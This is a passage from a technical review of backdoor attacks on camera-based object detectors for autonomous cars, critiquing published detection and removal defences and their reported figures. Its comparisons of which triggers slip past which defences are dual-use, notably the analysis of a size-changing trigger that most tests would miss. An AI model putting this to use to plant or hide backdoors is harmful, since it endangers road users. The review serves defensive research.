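A rule that brakes for any obstacle in the lidar data limits the damage but leaves the backdoor in the camera model. Developers would rather find the backdoor before the car drives, but the obvious ways to detect or remove it are not enough. Annotation reviews cannot catch clean-annotation attacks, and the Guangzhou team found no sign of the backdoor in the weights of its own backdoored Mask R-CNN. Two of the four *BadDet* attacks survived fine-tuning on clean images.

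Zhang and Liang appear to be the only researchers who have tested a defence on Mask R-CNN. They trained Mask R-CNN and three related detectors on COCO with a poisoning rate of 5%. The trigger was a white patch in the middle of an object, a tenth of the width and height of the object's box. They gave the patched objects boxes of zero size, so the models learned to miss objects with the patch.

### Comparing the two stages

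The test compares how the RPN and the class head judge the same region. Zhang and Liang expect a backdoor to sit mainly in one of these modules, so that the trigger makes the two disagree. For each proposal i, they calculate

s_i = |r_i − p_i|

where r_i is the RPN's score and p_i is the class head's. They discard differences below a small cut-off and average the rest. If the average exceeds 0.58, they classify the model as backdoored.

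Suppose the RPN gives a region around a child a score of 0.9, and the class head gives "person" a probability of 0.85. A cut-off of 0.1 would discard the difference of 0.05. If a trigger lowers the class head's probability to 0.1 but leaves the RPN's score unchanged, the difference grows to 0.8 and raises the average.

| Detector | Average disagreement, clean | Average disagreement, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
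| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Faster R-CNN with FPN | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The clean scores are high because the RPN passes on hundreds of regions and the class head rejects most of them. Their outputs often differ even in a model without a backdoor, and discarding the small differences raises the average further.

Mask R-CNN has the widest gap of the four detectors between clean and poisoned scores. The threshold of 0.58 separates all four pairs, but clean Faster R-CNN scores only 0.03 below it and poisoned Double-Head R-CNN only 0.03 above. Zhang and Liang trained five clean and five backdoored versions of each detector but report one score per group, without the spread. They do not explain how they chose the threshold or give a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the test would misjudge a single model.

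The test also needs a set of triggered images as input, but the user in Zhang and Liang's scenario has only a downloaded model and a small set of clean images. A user who had triggered images would already know the trigger and could simply check whether objects vanish. A backdoored model behaves almost normally on clean images, and the paper doesn't show that the model's two stages would disagree more than usual on them.

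It is also unclear whether Zhang and Liang ran the clean models on images with the white patches. They write that they calculated the scores on a clean dataset and a triggered one. If they ran the clean models only on clean images, the patches themselves may account for part of the gap between 0.51 and 0.72.

The test's main assumption is doubtful too. An annotation of zero size trains both the RPN and the class head to treat the object as background. If both modules learned the backdoor equally well, their outputs would agree that the object was background. The score of 0.72 suggests that the RPN learned it less well in this experiment, but an attacker could train the backdoor into both.

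Wang and colleagues evaluated the disagreement test on Faster R-CNN with attacks that affect a whole scene, using 18 backdoored and 18 clean models for each attack and dataset. Their defender knows nothing about the trigger. For BLINDING, the Detector Collapse attack that hides objects, the test had a ROC-AUC of 0.79 on PASCAL VOC and 0.60 on COCO. For BadDet's global misclassification attack, the ROC-AUC was 0.91 on PASCAL VOC and 0.40 on COCO.

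For SPONGE, which fills the output with false objects, the ROC-AUC was 0.00 on both datasets, meaning that practically every backdoored model showed less disagreement than every clean one. This is probably because SPONGE trains the RPN and the class head to report objects together. A defender who flagged unusually low scores as well as high ones would have caught these models.

### Resetting the suspect module

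To remove the backdoor, Zhang and Liang pick the module with the highest disagreement, replace its weights with random numbers and fine-tune the whole model on clean images. They vary the colours of these images and flip some of them. The reset is meant to erase the backdoor, and the fine-tuning is meant to restore the module's normal function.

The table shows Mask R-CNN's AP on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The triggered images have the patch but keep the correct annotations.

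| Mask R-CNN | AP, triggered images | AP, clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.098 | 0.373 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.313 |
| After reset and fine-tuning | 0.301 | 0.301 |

If these numbers are right, the repair works much better than fine-tuning alone. It also lowers AP on clean images by 7.2 points, or about a fifth, although the abstract gives the loss as under 4%. The other three detectors lose between 5.2 and 7.6 points. The 4% figure fits only if the repaired models are compared with ordinarily fine-tuned ones, since the largest shortfall is then 1.7 points. The paper's introduction also states that the repair reduces accuracy less than the baseline does, but this is true only for the plain Faster R-CNN.

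Another headline figure is a 90% improvement in the "backdoor removal rate", which the paper does not define. The figure probably refers to AP on triggered images, which is 84% to 95% higher for the repaired models than after ordinary fine-tuning, with an average of 89%. It does not mean that the repair removed 90% of the backdoors or restored 90% of the missing objects.

The two scores of 0.301 raise a more serious doubt. The paper lists six versions of AP for each detector, including separate values for small, medium and large objects, and after the repair all six are identical on triggered and clean images, to three decimal places, for all four detectors. Zhang and Liang present this as evidence that the backdoor is gone, but white patches on every object should change at least a few detections even in a model that never had a backdoor. In the Detector Collapse experiments, a trigger lowered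 a clean Faster R-CNN's mAP by more than four points. A copying error, or an evaluation that used the same images twice, seems more likely than 24 real matches. Until someone repeats the experiment, the score of 0.301 on triggered images is weak evidence that the repair worked.

The table does not include a model trained on clean data. Such a model's score on triggered images would show how much the patch alone lowers AP, and its score on clean images would show how much the poisoning had already reduced accuracy.

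The reset may not explain the whole improvement either. In a separate test on Faster R-CNN with FPN, reset and fine-tuning gave an AP of 0.262, colour changes raised it to 0.273, and flips raised it to 0.291. Zhang and Liang do not say whether the ordinary fine-tuning also used colour changes and flips. They also do not report how many clean images they used, which matters to anyone copying the repair.

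It is also unclear how the method picks the module to reset. The difference between the two modules' scores doesn't show which module is at fault. If the RPN gives 0.9 and the class head gives 0.1, either could be wrong. In the paper's examples, the backdoor is in the class head, but the paper doesn't list which module the repair reset in each detector.

The paper's most important omission for Mask R-CNN is mask AP. Its six scores are probably box AP, because it describes annotations as classes and boxes and does not report separate scores for boxes and masks. We therefore cannot tell from them whether the repaired model still outlines objects well. The attack should have done little harm to the mask head, which learns nothing from objects annotated with zero size. The repair could still make the masks worse, because fine-tuning changes the backbone features that the mask head uses.

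### Checking each image while the car drives

Detector Cleanse, the defence in *BadDet*, looks for triggered images instead of backdoored models. For each box that the detector outputs, it blends that part of the image with 100 crops of clean objects, one at a time, and runs the detector on the results. It then calculates the average entropy of the class probabilities,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy measures how undecided the model is. If it gives "person" 97% and one other class 3%, H is 0.13. If it gives each 50%, H is 0.69.

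Detector Cleanse blends each detected object with parts of other objects and measures the entropy of the class prediction, which rises as the detector becomes less certain. Blending a clean car with parts of dogs and chairs should raise the entropy. A trigger that makes the detector predict "person" may still work after blending, so the detector stays certain and the entropy is unusually low. In a disappearance attack, the trigger lowers the detector's confidence in the true class without raising it for another, so the entropy is unusually high. Detector Cleanse therefore flags an image if the entropy of any box falls outside a normal range, which the user estimates from clean objects.

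Chan and colleagues tested this on Faster R-CNN with 500 clean and 500 triggered VOC images per attack. With a range of 0.21 to 0.81, they report that it missed 4.1% of triggered images for generation, 6.2% for regional misclassification and 7.7% for disappearance, with false alarms of about 5%. In each case, the accuracy and the two error rates add up to exactly 100%. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, that can happen only if the error rates are shares of all 1,000 images. The true rates are therefore twice as high:

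| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Triggered images missed (%) | Clean images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 91.0 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Regional misclassification | 88.6 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Disappearance | 87.3 | 15.4 | 10.0 |

Accuracy for global misclassification was only 82.6%. An adapted version of STRIP missed at least 30% of triggered images.

In a car that processes ten images a second, flagging 10% of clean images would mean about one false alarm a second. The rate would probably be higher for street scenes, which contain many objects, because one unusual box is enough to flag the whole image. If each clean box had an independent 5% chance of falling outside the range, an image with two boxes would be flagged about 10% of the time, and an image with nine, the average number of cars in a Cityscapes image, about 37% of the time. A wider range causes fewer false alarms but misses more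 triggers. With a range of 0.16 to 0.86, Detector Cleanse flagged about 5% of clean images and missed 18% of images with the disappearance trigger.

Detector Cleanse examines only boxes that the detector outputs, so it has nothing to examine when a disappearance attack removes every trace of a person. The amount of computation is another obstacle, since an image with ten boxes requires 1,000 blended regions.

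In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also study how to recognise triggered images during use. They too consider this harder for detectors than for classifiers, because a detector outputs many objects per image.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A user who has the model but no triggered images can try to reconstruct the trigger, a method called trigger inversion. For an image classifier f, the search looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which marks the pattern's position, that minimise

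Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), c) + β·|m|

over a few clean images x. The first term is small if the pattern turns the images into class c, and the second keeps the pattern small. If a tiny pattern is enough to change almost every image, the model probably has a backdoor. The defender repeats the search for every suspected pair of original and target classes.

This works badly on object detectors. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem to the large number of candidate boxes. In one model with a misclassification backdoor, 84 boxes lay close to the attacked object, but the real trigger changed the class of only about ten. A search that tries to change all 84 is guided mostly by boxes that the backdoor doesn't affect.

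Disappearance causes the opposite problem, because the search can seem almost successful while the detector still reports the object. In another model, 85% of the boxes around the object already counted as background without the trigger. If these boxes have a background probability of 99% and the other 15% have one of 50%, the average loss is only about 0.11.

Django gives each box a different weight in the search, with the highest weights for boxes that overlap the object well and have begun to change class but have not finished. It updates the weights during the search, so boxes that have already changed class count less. Shen and colleagues tested the method on 168 models, with three detector designs and three datasets. They report a ROC-AUC up to 0.38 higher than that of older methods. Django needs the model's parameters and ten clean images per class, and it covers only patches that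 make the model misclassify objects or fail to detect them.

*ODSCAN*, by Cheng and colleagues, extends trigger inversion to backdoors that create false objects or shift boxes. It limits the search to effects on nearby objects and to the class pairs most likely to be involved. In the 2023 competition with NIST's detectors, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.926, against 0.763 for the second-best entry, and took about seven minutes per model. The user again needs the model's weights and a few clean images, usually 20 per class.

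*ODSCAN* did not repeat this success on the models that Wang and colleagues trained. It classified every model as clean in all 12 combinations of scene-wide attack, dataset and detector. These attacks violate its assumptions about nearby objects and class pairs. The trigger's appearance was also a problem because, according to Wang and colleagues, *ODSCAN* looks for patches of a single colour and cannot reconstruct a chessboard. Increasing the number of search steps from 30 to 100 made no difference. In 18 further combinations, which included BadDet's more local attacks, its average ROC-AUC was 0.58. A clean result from *ODSCAN* is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor with a patterned trigger.

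### Counting classes before the final filter

In the same paper, published in August 2026, Wang and colleagues propose a different test, DistScan, which needs no trigger and no access to the weights. It uses the raw predictions a detector makes before non-maximum suppression. They found that in a clean model, the classes of these predictions occur roughly as often as in the training data. A backdoor shifts the proportions even on images without a trigger. For example, an attack that makes the model mistake objects for people also makes it predict "person" slightly too often on these images, although most of these predictions are too weak to appear in the output.

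DistScan measures the shift with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution of classes in the training data, Q is the distribution in the raw predictions and M is their average, the divergence is

JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The score is 0 if the distributions are equal and 0.69 if they have no class in common. For a dataset with 70% cars and 30% people, a model that predicted each class half the time would score 0.02. DistScan flags a model if its score exceeds a threshold.

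Across 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models, DistScan correctly classified an average of 97% as backdoored or clean. On Faster R-CNN, it found 83% to 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the attack and the dataset, with no false alarms.

These results probably overstate how well DistScan would work in practice. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the same models, although they also tested a threshold based only on clean models. They also kept only backdoored models whose mAP fell below 5% on triggered images. This filter would have excluded BadDet's disappearance attack, which barely changes overall mAP. In the 18 further combinations, where they included that attack, DistScan's average ROC-AUC was 0.87, still better than the 0.73 of Zhang and Liang's test.

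DistScan is also sensitive to its settings on Faster R-CNN. It works on crops that each show one object, and it ignores predictions with a confidence below 0.0005. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to 68% when it used randomly chosen whole images instead of these crops. Raising the confidence limit to 0.001 left accuracy unchanged on VOC but reduced it from 95% to 68% on COCO. Mask R-CNN has the same class head, so DistScan should apply to it, but a user would need known clean and backdoored models to find the right settings.

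The user also has to know how often each class occurred in the training data. Wang and colleagues point out that many model publishers document this, but in their threat model the attacker controls the training and could also publish false counts. If a developer trained on a poisoned dataset and counted the classes in it, the counts would include the false annotations, so the reference might shift in the same direction as the model.

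### Cleaning the image

A developer who finds a backdoor through testing still has no usable model. *ODPure* (September 2026) tries to remove triggers from the input so that the developer can keep using the backdoored detector.

*ODPure* makes 45 damaged copies of each image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths. A diffusion model, which has learned from other images what photographs normally look like, restores each copy. The detector then runs on all 45 restored copies. *ODPure* groups similar boxes of the same class, discards those without enough support, and keeps the most confident box in each group. The detector should find a real car in most of the copies, but a false object should disappear whenever the damage has destroyed the trigger.

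The table shows the attack success rate on Faster R-CNN and COCO before and after cleaning, in percent.

| Attack | Chessboard | Poké Ball | White patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 91.9 → 16.3 | 90.9 → 34.9 | 91.1 → 70.9 |
| Disappearance | 81.7 → 28.0 | 76.1 → 21.3 | 86.6 → 38.5 |
| Generation | 95.4 → 0.0 | 97.6 → 12.0 | 92.6 → 51.2 |

Cleaning hardly affects mAP on most of these models. It works well against the chessboard trigger but much less well against a plain white patch, the kind of trigger that Zhang and Liang used on Mask R-CNN. A white patch has no fine pattern for blur or noise to destroy, and the diffusion model may restore it as part of the scene. The paper claims that *ODPure* still reduces the success rate by over 60% for white patches, but the largest reduction in its results is 56%.

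*ODPure* takes about 15 seconds per image on a fast graphics card. A car at 50 km/h would travel more than 200 m in that time. The paper suggests using the method in the cloud, for safety audits or for cleaning datasets, and says faster diffusion models may eventually make it usable in a vehicle.

Using a single damaged copy would be much faster and might work almost as well. With YOLOv5 on COCO, blurring and restoring the image once cut the disappearance attack's success rate from 99.9% to 30.0%, while using all 45 copies cut it to 25.4%. The gap was larger on VOC, where the rate was 37.4% with one copy and 20.8% with all 45. But the team knew that blur worked best because they had tested each kind of damage on their own trigger, which a user could not do.

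### A vehicle with the right class and the wrong size

Nobody appears to have tested these defences on a trigger like the one from 2018, which changes a vehicle's predicted size but still lets the model detect and classify it correctly. How they would respond has to be inferred from what each one measures, and depends on how much the box shrinks. For the earlier example of a car with a 200 by 100 pixel box, a false box of 160 by 80 has an IoU of 0.64 with the true one, and a false box of 100 by 50 has an IoU of 0.25.

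| Defence | What it examines | Would it notice 160 by 80? | Would it notice 100 by 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module disagreement | Object score and class score | No | Perhaps |
| Detector Cleanse | Class probabilities | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Django | Class of boxes on the object | No | Perhaps |
| *ODSCAN* | Class of boxes on and near the object | Probably not | Probably |
| DistScan | Class counts | Probably not | Probably not |

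The larger false box changes only the size targets in training, so it does not make the RPN and the class head disagree. Zhang and Liang's algorithm reads out the model's predicted box for each proposal but never uses it. Wang and colleagues deliberately ignore the position and size of boxes, because the training data provide no obvious standard for them. Such a standard might not help much, because a model that recognises the trigger can leave the boxes of clean cars almost unchanged.

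The half-size box is easier to notice because the class head learns to reject full-size proposals on triggered cars, so Django might find the trigger while searching for a disappearance attack. The definition of a backdoor in *ODSCAN* explicitly covers this case, since it allows the replacement box to have a different shape and position. Cheng and colleagues treat a moved box as one candidate lost and another gained. This fits the half-size box fairly well, but not a small correction by the box head, where the same proposal is classified as a car throughout.

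*ODPure* does not need to recognise the attack, but it could choose a box of the wrong size. It groups two boxes if the sum of 1 − IoU and the distance between their centres is at most 0.5. For the true box and the 160 by 80 one, the sum is 0.36, so they fall into one group. *ODPure* then keeps the box with the highest confidence, which could be the wrong one even if the trigger survived in only one of the 45 copies. Taking the median size of the group would be safer. For the true box and the half-size one, the sum is 0.75, so they normally form separate groups. If the trigger survived in 12 copies and failed in 33, both groups would have enough support, and the system would report two cars in the same place.

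Resetting the box head and fine-tuning it on correct annotations might remove either version of the attack, but a developer would first need a reason to suspect the box head. Trigger inversion could provide one if it searched for a small patch that makes the box head shrink a well-placed proposal, rather than a patch that changes a car's class. No one seems to have tried this search, but it may even be easier than searching for a change of class, because the box head's width and height outputs vary continuously.
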